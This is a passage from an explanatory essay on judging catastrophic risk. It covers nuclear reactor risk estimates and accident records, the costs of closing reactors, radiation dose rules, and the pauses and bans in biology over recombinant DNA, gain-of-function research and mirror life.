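The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the figure for overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, for example to compare two designs. Such a comparison can be sound even when both estimates are wrong, because an error that affects both equally does not change which design is rated safer. Today, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines probabilistic risk assessment with engineering judgement in much of its work.

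Even some defenders of the 1975 estimate agreed that it was less certain than it looked. Consultants at Science Applications argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the risk figures were most likely 12 times too high and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than four. But they concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*) that he thought Rasmussen himself agreed about the uncertainty.

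### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

In March 1979, about two months after Hendrie wrote to Congress, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactive material got out. Rasmussen's team had analysed this general kind of accident and correctly concluded that such a meltdown would probably kill nobody.

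In 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lost control of a reactor during a safety test. It exploded and burned for days. The reactor's design allowed a power surge that American designs did not, and it lacked a containment building like theirs. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives a United Nations scientific committee's figures for thyroid cancer among people who were under 18 at the time. They developed about 20,000 cases between 1991 and 2015, and radiation from Chernobyl caused about 5,000 of these. Doctors can usually cure thyroid cancer.

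The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was much higher than its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared for. The company's engineers first planned for waves of about 3 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile reached on that coast in 1960. They later raised the figure to about 6 metres. In 2008 they calculated that if a great earthquake like one recorded further north struck off Fukushima, the tsunami would be more than 15 metres high at the plant. Managers asked outside experts to study the question and did not build higher defences in the meantime.

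On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and waves of about 14 metres then flooded it. The water disabled almost all the emergency generators and much of the equipment for distributing their power. Three reactors melted down. The loss of power was a common-cause failure, a kind that the Lewis review had said the 1975 study could not quantify.

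The original planners made the same mistake as the flood-plain residents in section 1, who prepared only for the largest flood in recent memory. By 2008, however, the company had a calculation that indicated the danger. Acting on it would have been expensive, so a distorted incentive may have mattered as much as misjudgement.

### Did the record refute the estimate?

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four meltdowns in power reactors by the end of 2011: a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The world's reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years, so the rate was about one meltdown in 3,700 reactor-years, more than five times the 1975 estimate. Because there were so few accidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. If the 1975 estimate had been right for every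 reactor, the expected number of meltdowns would have been 0.74, and the chance of four or more would have been below 1%.

Rose and Sweeting counted Fukushima once because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Counting each reactor separately would raise the rate to about one in 2,500. Leaving out the small accident near Dumfries would lower it to about one in 4,900.

A more serious objection is that the calculation treats all reactors as equally dangerous. Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors. The reactors at Chernobyl and Dumfries had different designs, so their accidents are a poor test of the team's estimate. American reactors had one meltdown in 3,731 reactor-years. The 1975 estimate implies a 17% chance of at least one meltdown in that time, so the American record alone is weak evidence against it. Fukushima's reactors were of an American type, but the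 danger from a tsunami depends on the site.

The worldwide figure is more useful for judging how dangerous nuclear power is in practice. People build flawed reactors and put them in bad places, and an estimate for a well-understood American plant leaves much of that out. But the worldwide figure overstates the risk of a modern reactor if designers and operators have learned from the accidents.

There is some evidence that nuclear reactors have become safer. Using a list compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, Rose and Sweeting found that the yearly rate of known accidents and smaller incidents fell from 0.01 per reactor in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. A shorter list from the *Guardian* newspaper showed no clear improvement after the first few years. Both lists may be incomplete. Sovacool's list includes 54 known accidents in the United States, but the rate elsewhere would imply about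 15. This could mean that American reactors failed more often or that Americans reported more of their failures.

Governments report significant events to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the public can see the reports for only 12 months. In a separate article, *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), Rose and Sweeting argue that the public cannot make a fully informed decision without better data. They also see their results as support for the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which says that major accidents are unavoidable in nuclear reactors. A count of meltdowns cannot establish this, because the count would be the same if each accident had been avoidable.

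The number of accidents is also a poor guide to the damage they cause. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, analysed 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. They found that accidents costing at least $20 million had become less frequent per reactor since the 1970s. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley and colleagues estimated their frequency in 2014 at 1 to 1.4 a year worldwide. But Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents, so an average damage per accident that left it out would be about 2.5 times too low. An even larger accident could raise the average again, so a falling number of accidents does not prove that the expected damage is falling.

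### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Section 1 gave Ord's formula for correcting a calculated risk by the chance that the calculation is flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how large the correction can be. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the probability of a catastrophe is still only one in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, so the total risk is about 1,000 times the reported figure.

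A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. These figures come mostly from medicine. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but probably not thousands of times fewer.

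An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. If each had a 99% chance of being right, given that the earlier parts were right, the whole argument would have a 97% chance of being sound. A calculation failure lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. At Fukushima, the engineers' theory of how waves travel was good enough, but their model left out earthquakes like the one that caused the disaster.

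The correction has little effect on a moderate risk. If there were a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the flaw implied a risk of one in 1,000 per reactor-year, the 1975 estimate for meltdowns would rise by only 2%. To explain the worldwide record, the chance of a flaw would have to be much larger. For example, a 10% chance that the team had overlooked something that would melt a reactor once in 500 years would bring the total to about one in 4,000. The correction matters far more for the worst accident in the 1975 study, which would quickly kill 3,300 people. The team put its probability at about one in a billion per reactor-year, or 1 in 250,000 for 100 reactors over 40 years. If the true figure were one in a million per reactor-year, as in the example, the chance over the same period would be 1 in 250.

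Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction will raise it. This is their reply to the objection that a flaw could just as well mean the report had overestimated the risk. Estimates close to 100% should come down for the same reason. A second, independent argument for a technology's safety helps a great deal, which answers the objection that no technology could ever pass because every argument might be flawed. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. This only holds if the arguments are independent, and they are not if two teams use the same data or overlook the same earthquake.

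The numbers for a flawed argument are guesses, and someone who wanted to block a project could choose large ones. The formula is therefore better for exposing false precision than for producing a new estimate. In an extreme case described in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particle collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, and the chance of an error in the argument limits how small anyone can claim the danger is. The figure may still be good evidence that the danger is small.

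### Deaths from nuclear power and from its rivals

A country that gives up nuclear power has to replace that electricity or use less. Our World in Data, a research website, compares energy sources by the number of deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 |
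| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Scientists dispute how many cancer deaths to attribute to Chernobyl, which affects the figure but makes little difference to the comparison with fossil fuels. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1950s, so nuclear power would have had to kill about 280,000 people to be as deadly as gas, and about 2.5 million to be as deadly as coal. If Chernobyl eventually killed 100,000 people, far more than official bodies expect, nuclear power would still have caused only about one death per terawatt-hour.

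These are averages from the past, and Wheatley and colleagues' results show how much a single accident can change an average. But coal kills people every year in normal operation, through air pollution that rarely makes the news. Fear of nuclear accidents, which psychologists have linked to dread, may lead voters to accept a larger danger to avoid a smaller one.

### The price of closing reactors

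Germany offers a test. Its government shut several reactors soon after Fukushima and decided to close the rest by 2022, though the last three ran until April 2023. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used a machine-learning model and hourly data on power plants to estimate how much each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running, then compared the estimates with what the plants actually produced.

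Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the phase-out cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from fossil fuels killed people. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, an industry report on an earlier version of the paper, puts the extra deaths at 1,100 a year. That version also had higher cost estimates, so its death estimate may be too high as well. Both estimates depend on a model of what would have happened if Germany had not closed its reactors, and on assumptions about how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes.

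Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. If the phase-out closed ten reactors, and each would have had a one in 3,700 chance of melting down each year (Rose and Sweeting's worldwide rate), the chance of a meltdown would have been about 0.27% a year. An accident would have to cost between €1.1 trillion and €3 trillion to justify the closures. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation, clean-up and decommissioning after Fukushima would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then worth less than €200 billion.

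Even at the highest accident rate in Rose and Sweeting's range, an accident would have to cost at least €430 billion for the phase-out to be worth its cost. An accident near a large German city could conceivably cost that much, since more of the fallout could land on populated areas than at Fukushima, where the wind carried most of it out to sea. But the case for the phase-out would then depend on both a high accident rate and a very severe accident.

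Japan shut down all its reactors in the years after Fukushima and replaced much of their output with imported fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, compares regions where prices rose by different amounts. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. If the results hold for the whole country, higher prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident did.

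Neidell and colleagues attribute an estimated 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima, and cite projections of about 130 deaths from radiation. The response to the accident may therefore have killed far more people than the radiation will. Officials may still have been right to evacuate everyone, because more people would have received high doses if they had stayed, and officials did not know how much worse the accident would get. The estimate for electricity prices is also uncertain. Japan's government was urging people to save power, and if those appeals were stronger in regions that had lost more nuclear power, they could account for part of the effect.

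### How low should radiation doses be?

Nuclear plants also expose workers and neighbours to small doses of radiation in normal operation. American plants have to keep doses below fixed limits, and for about 50 years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required them to reduce doses further, to levels "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that this rule is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe.

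High doses of radiation clearly cause cancer, but the effect of low doses is very hard to measure. The radiation researcher David Brenner points out in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that about 40% of Americans develop cancer anyway. Suppose a dose of 10,000 millirem raises this to 41%, which is close to standard estimates. Researchers would have to compare about 38,000 exposed people with as many unexposed people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 millirem, the yearly limit for the public, the linear model implies an effect 100 times smaller, so researchers would need about 380 million people in each group.

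Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) makes the case for looser rules, drawing on a review by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory. The researchers found that studies had generally shown no statistically significant harm from doses below 10,000 millirem received slowly. They also cited evidence that cells repair damage from low doses, and proposed raising the public limit to 500 millirem a year. The average American already receives about 620 millirem a year, half from natural sources and half from medical scans. But a study too small to detect a risk cannot rule it out, and evidence that cells repair some damage does not show that they repair all of it.

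In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the commission to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, as part of an effort to expand nuclear power. The commission published its proposal on 15 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the proposal would keep the linear model, because the evidence did not establish a dose below which radiation is definitely safe, but drop ALARA. The general limits would stay at 5,000 millirem a year for workers and 100 for the public, although some workers could receive more in special circumstances. Public comments closed on 31 August, and the rule could take effect early in 2027.

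The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to telling drivers to stay below 55 miles an hour and also to drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable, which would leave nobody sure what speed was acceptable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replies that without ALARA companies would lose an incentive to protect workers and the public. WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the commission expects doses to stay far below the limits, partly because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. Records of workers' doses could later show whether the commission or Lyman was right.

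Regulators can accept the linear model without demanding that companies spend heavily on tiny reductions in dose. On the figures above, one millirem adds one in a million to a person's risk of cancer. If half of such cancers are fatal and a life is worth $7 million, as in section 2, it is worth paying about $3.50 to spare one person one millirem. People who live within a few miles of a nuclear plant receive about 0.1 millirem a year from it, so removing that dose would be worth about 35 cents a year for each of them. If a rule set such a price, companies would know what "reasonable" means. That would meet Nieh's objection while preserving some of the incentive Lyman wants to keep.

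### Reasons for opposition that are not biases

People can oppose nuclear power without misjudging the risk of an accident. Spent fuel remains dangerous for many thousands of years, and the people who will live near it in the future cannot consent to that risk. People who live near a plant may object that others decided to put it there. Rasmussen's team calculated the risk but left it to wider society to decide whether it was acceptable. Distrust can also be reasonable, since the commission endorsed a summary that it later disowned.

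Other opponents think new reactors cost too much compared with wind or solar power. They may be right even if reactors are perfectly safe, but their argument partly depends on the dispute about safety, because unnecessarily strict rules would make reactors more expensive.

The spread of nuclear weapons is the objection to nuclear power most relevant to global catastrophe, because the technology that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. The world's reactors produce about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year. On the figures above, producing that with gas would kill roughly 7,600 people a year. If civilian nuclear power raised the yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people by 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives a year. That is more than nuclear power saves compared with gas, though much less than it saves compared with coal. Nobody knows whether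 the real increase is larger or smaller, or whether there is any.

These objections are stronger reasons not to build a reactor than to close one early. When Germany began its phase-out, it had already paid to build its reactors and already had to store decades of waste. Closing them did little to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. A majority might still have preferred to live without reactors, even if closing them cost billions of euros a year and led to many deaths from air pollution. But voters could make that choice knowingly only if someone had told them about the expense and the deaths. Jarvis and colleagues stress the need to inform the public and policymakers about the harm from polluted air.

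## What happened when biologists paused their own research?

Biologists have sometimes tried to assess the risk of an experiment before running it, whereas engineers estimated the odds of a meltdown only after companies had built reactors. Biologists paused some work with recombinant DNA in 1974 and some work on bird flu in 2012. In 2024 a group of them asked that nobody make mirror life, a kind of organism that does not yet exist.

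### The moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to use the method to put DNA from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard of the plan and telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg put off the experiment.

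In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They had no evidence that such bacteria would be dangerous and no power to enforce a moratorium, but researchers appear to have complied. If one laboratory had gone ahead, the others' restraint would have achieved little, which is the unilateralist's curse described in section 4.

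About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should follow the moratorium. Nearly all were scientists, though the organisers also invited a few lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days they agreed to replace the moratorium with containment matched to the estimated risk, ranging from good laboratory practice for seemingly harmless experiments to a sealed room for more worrying ones. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They agreed that a few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens, should still not be done.

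The weakened bacteria added a layer of protection that did not depend on physical containment. If bacteria escaped from one experiment in 100, and an escaped strain could establish itself one time in 1,000, both would happen in one experiment in 100,000. A technician who left a door open might let bacteria out, but would not make them better at surviving outside the lab. At Fukushima, by contrast, a single tsunami disabled several safety systems at once.

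In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines that bound only the researchers it funded.

### Why the rules became looser

The risk estimates behind these rules were guesses, and researchers set out to test them. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived so poorly in the gut that it was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then ran an experiment close to what Pollack had originally feared, putting DNA from a mouse virus into the weakened bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria almost never infected the mice. The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

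The pause therefore had option value. The full moratorium lasted only seven months, after which low-risk work went ahead while researchers studied the rest. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model (section 2), much the same order is best for any new technology, starting where failure would do the least harm.

Some experiments with animal viruses waited for four years or more. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later considered the episode a mistake. Researchers first made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. Both steps might have come sooner without the rules, but nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner.

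### Does Asilomar deserve its reputation?

Admirers of Asilomar say that scientists faced a danger openly, agreed on precautions and kept the public's trust. Biologists have since done many millions of experiments with recombinant DNA without a disaster. Even one million such experiments would suggest that the risk per experiment is below about three in a million. But this record supports the admirers' case less than it seems to, because the participants in 1975 did not have it, and we cannot tell from it whether containment prevented accidents or there was little to prevent. The case for the moratorium is that the danger was unknown but could be investigated, and a short delay would do little harm.

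The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda so that the meeting could concentrate on accidents. Yet the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was then setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons. Discussing weapons would probably not have stopped the programme, which continued after a treaty banning biological weapons came into force in March 1975. But the conference gave governments only rules for preventing laboratory accidents, with no plan for dealing with laboratories that intended harm.

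Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had made public policy in private. The scientists had an interest in the result, since they wanted to resume their work and avoid stricter laws. The public had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, after the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A board of residents heard both sides for several months, then recommended that the work go ahead with slightly stricter safeguards than the NIH required. One city cannot show how the public would behave everywhere, but these residents were less fearful and obstructive than some scientists had expected.

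### Bird flu and the pause of 2012

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. Much of it is harmless. The controversy is about experiments that might make pathogens deadlier, more contagious or able to infect new species.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, found that altered H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. About 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the natural virus hardly ever passed between people. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who opposes such work, recalls that journalists first reported the work and only "a tiny number of scientists" took up the issue. In *Headwinds and harm*, he calls resistance from researchers the one constant in the dispute since then.

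At Asilomar the scientists had discussed whether to do certain experiments, but the flu experiments were already finished, so the first dispute was about publishing them. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the two teams to leave out important details, then changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. Meanwhile 39 flu researchers had announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. No new measurement of the risk had appeared when they ended the pause in January 2013. They said that they had explained the benefits and that governments had had time to review their rules.

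Supporters said the research helped scientists understand how flu adapts to new hosts, develop vaccines and watch for dangerous strains. According to Beckstead and Ord, opponents replied that making the virus more transmissible did little to help develop vaccines. The opponents also thought it was of limited use for surveillance, because laboratories often sequence natural samples long after collecting them. And a finding about one strain may not hold for another, because a mutation's effect depends on the virus's other genes.

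Researchers can also make a pathogen more dangerous by accident. In 2001 an Australian team modified the mousepox virus, which is normally not fatal in mice, and found that the new version killed 60% of them, including animals immune to the original virus. A rule that applied only to researchers who intended to make a pathogen deadlier would not have covered this experiment.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

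In the summer of 2014 American government laboratories reported several lapses. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of the lapses involved gain-of-function research, but in October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work that might make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

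The NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, about $1 million to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. Its 2016 report ran to more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon lacked good data on how often people make mistakes in laboratories, so it mostly compared altered pathogens with natural ones and did not try to estimate how likely a pandemic was. After studying the results, the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight.

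Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new system that required a government panel to review the most worrying proposals before the NIH could fund them. Only a few projects ever reached the panel. The pause thus ended because officials had agreed on a review procedure. The assessment had narrowed the problem to a small class of experiments but had not shown that they were safe.

### How likely is a laboratory to cause a pandemic?

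Published answers to this question differ by a factor of millions. The usual method is to multiply the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads out of control and by the number of people who would die.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that such research would start a pandemic. They used American records to estimate that a high-security laboratory had a 0.2% chance per year of an infection, and they put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying these gives a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. A pandemic might kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, so at the higher risk the expected toll would be 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

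Fouchier replied in 2015 that these records came from laboratories unlike his own, where staff had vaccines, breathing equipment and antiviral drugs, and would go into quarantine after an accident. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution and concluded that his research would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. That rate is over three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate.

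Part of the gap reflects a real difference between an average laboratory and a very careful one. Fouchier's result also assumes that the precautions fail independently, but a worker who doesn't notice an accident will neither take the drugs nor go into quarantine. Ord's correction for flawed arguments, from section 5, raises the estimate further. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's argument is flawed, and the lowest rival estimate is right in that case, the risk is about one in 10 million per year, which is still small but more than 3,000 times his figure.

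The chance that one infection starts a lasting epidemic is also hard to know, and depends on more than how contagious the virus is. Suppose each patient infects two others on average. If that number varies only by chance, a single case has about an 80% chance of starting a lasting epidemic. If most patients infect nobody and a few infect many, as happened with SARS, the chance is about 16%. Nobody can measure this variation for a virus that has never infected people, and a result in ferrets may not apply to humans.

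Another way to estimate the risk is to count actual pandemics. The flu virus that spread worldwide in 1977 was almost identical to strains from around 1950. It would have changed far more if it had been circulating since then, so it probably came from a stored sample, perhaps in a vaccine trial. One such event in about 50 years is compatible with a rate anywhere from one every 9 years to one every 2,000 years. If Covid-19 also came from a laboratory, which investigators have not settled, the range would be one every 7 years to one every 200 years. Neither range is specific to gain-of-function research, since the 1977 virus was natural.

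The people who produced the estimates had also taken sides in the debate. Fouchier was defending his own laboratory, and Lipsitch and Inglesby were arguing for a moratorium. Their positions don't make either side wrong, but they are a good reason to check the assumptions that affected the estimates most.

Better records of accidents would help. The guidelines that grew out of Asilomar cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they miss accidents with unmodified pathogens. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and set fewer rules for low-risk work. Institutions would have to report, among other things, every infection caught in a laboratory and any incident at the two highest levels of containment, according to a table of the changes from NIH (2026). To turn those reports into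 an accident rate, researchers would also need to know how many people did the work and for how long.

### From a pause to a ban

In May 2024 President Joe Biden's administration published a broader oversight policy, due to take effect a year later. Wain-Hobson thought it moved towards more safety but was not strong. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was to start, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* points out that the order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy and that they missed the deadline; they took 441 days.

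The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) sets out the new rules. Federal agencies may not fund research that is meant to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. If a project might have such an outcome, an agency can fund it after an independent body has confirmed that the ban does not cover it.

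Scientists first declare in writing whether their proposal falls under the rules. Their institution checks the declaration, and a panel of at least five experts there helps weigh the risks and benefits of borderline projects. The independent body then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that the rules do not apply. After a false declaration, a researcher or institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

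Audits and penalties partly correct scientists' incentive to describe their own work as safe, but they also create an incentive to be too cautious. A scientist who would lose five years of funding for misjudging a borderline case may drop a useful project that the independent body would have approved, and the loss would go unrecorded.

As of early October 2026, the ban is not yet fully in operation. Agencies have until mid-November to issue guidance, and the 2025 suspension remains in force until they have issued it and the review system exists. The ban does not cover privately funded research, but institutions that also receive federal money for the life sciences must report it. The policy also permits most purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, as long as nobody makes them. The White House will convene a group to monitor how AI is changing such research.

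Microbiologists object that the ban has risks of its own. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safe facilities and training than risk "prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness". The society thinks the ban's definitions are so broad that they will hinder the response to future outbreaks. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) have similar fears.

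Wain-Hobson replies that such critics confuse gain-of-function research in general with the dangerous kind. He strongly supports studying dangerous natural viruses. When the Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, earlier research let scientists tell the public that it does not spread easily between people. But he asks for one example of a drug, vaccine or test that came from making a virus more dangerous. If nobody can give one after 15 years of argument, the benefits are probably modest. The lack of examples does not prove that there are no benefits, because few teams have done this research and the American government has suspended funding for it for much of that time.

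### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" parts and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. In a mirror organism, which nobody has made, every such molecule would be reversed.

In December 2024, 38 researchers argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Some of them had hoped to make the bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that there was much danger. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, mirror life had seemed harmless because they expected it to barely interact with ordinary life.

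In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that this lack of interaction is the danger. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and experiments have shown that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. An escaped strain could therefore spread like an invasive species with few predators. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

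They doubt that containment would be enough. Engineers could make the bacteria depend on a substance that does not occur in nature, which would be a modern form of Asilomar's biological barrier. But evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and someone could remove it on purpose. New drugs might protect some people and crops, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

Adamala and colleagues foresee only small benefits from mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules can serve as long-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. The researchers therefore want no new restrictions on that chemistry. They recommend that funders refuse to support the creation of mirror bacteria, and that governments prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

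### The replies, and what has happened since

The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that a Dr Perrin thought the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond, what bacteria need to cause disease, and the many drugs that might work. British government advisers have also noted that a reversed structure might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that others doubt the wisdom of raising an alarm or calling for a moratorium before anyone has shown that mirror life is possible.

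These are good reasons to think a catastrophe is less likely, but they may not change the decision. Suppose a catastrophe required four things: the bacteria escape, they survive in the wild, immune systems fail to stop them, and drugs and other defences also fail. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the total risk is about 6%. If a critic lowers each chance to 10%, the total is 0.01%. In section 2's invented example, without the option to wait, a benefit of 100 justified a risk of up to about 1%. If the benefit is only 1 and the loss is the same, the limit falls to about 0.01%, so even the critic should hesitate. These numbers are invented, and they matter less than how little we would lose by not making the organism.

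Waiting may also teach people less than it did after 1974. Rowe and Martin could test weakened bacteria on mice in a sealed laboratory. The equivalent test for mirror life would require someone to create a mirror organism. Fady (2025), in *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base*, sets out priorities for safe research and considers possible proxies for such an organism. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how single mirror molecules affect the immune system. Such work could weaken the case for a ban, though it might never eliminate that case.

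The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains why restraint should be easier with mirror bacteria than it was with nuclear weapons. Physicists raised the alarm about a technology that states already had and that gave them a military advantage, whereas nobody has mirror bacteria and hardly anyone expects to gain much from them.

Governments and scientific bodies have slowly moved in that direction. In February 2025, participants at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, went further and recommended a global moratorium. Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, which describes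 these steps, reports that Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed.

The American policy of July 2026 is stronger, though it deals with mirror life in a footnote, which classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. Federal agencies therefore may not fund it. The ban does not cover private funding, and no treaty forbids creating mirror organisms. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

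The harder dispute is about the research that leads up to a mirror cell. Chemists who make mirror proteins for medicine are also making parts that someone could later use in a mirror organism. In September 2025 one of these chemists, Ting Zhu, discussed in *Nature* whether research on mirror molecules should stop, shortly before meetings in Manchester and Washington on which research to limit. Limiting only work on complete mirror genomes would sacrifice little for now. Extending the limit to shorter molecules would be safer but could delay useful drugs, so the small benefit of mirror bacteria would no longer be enough to decide the question.

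### Which errors did each process catch?

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain of function | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Scientists in the field | Journalists and a few scientists | Scientists, some of whom had hoped to make it |
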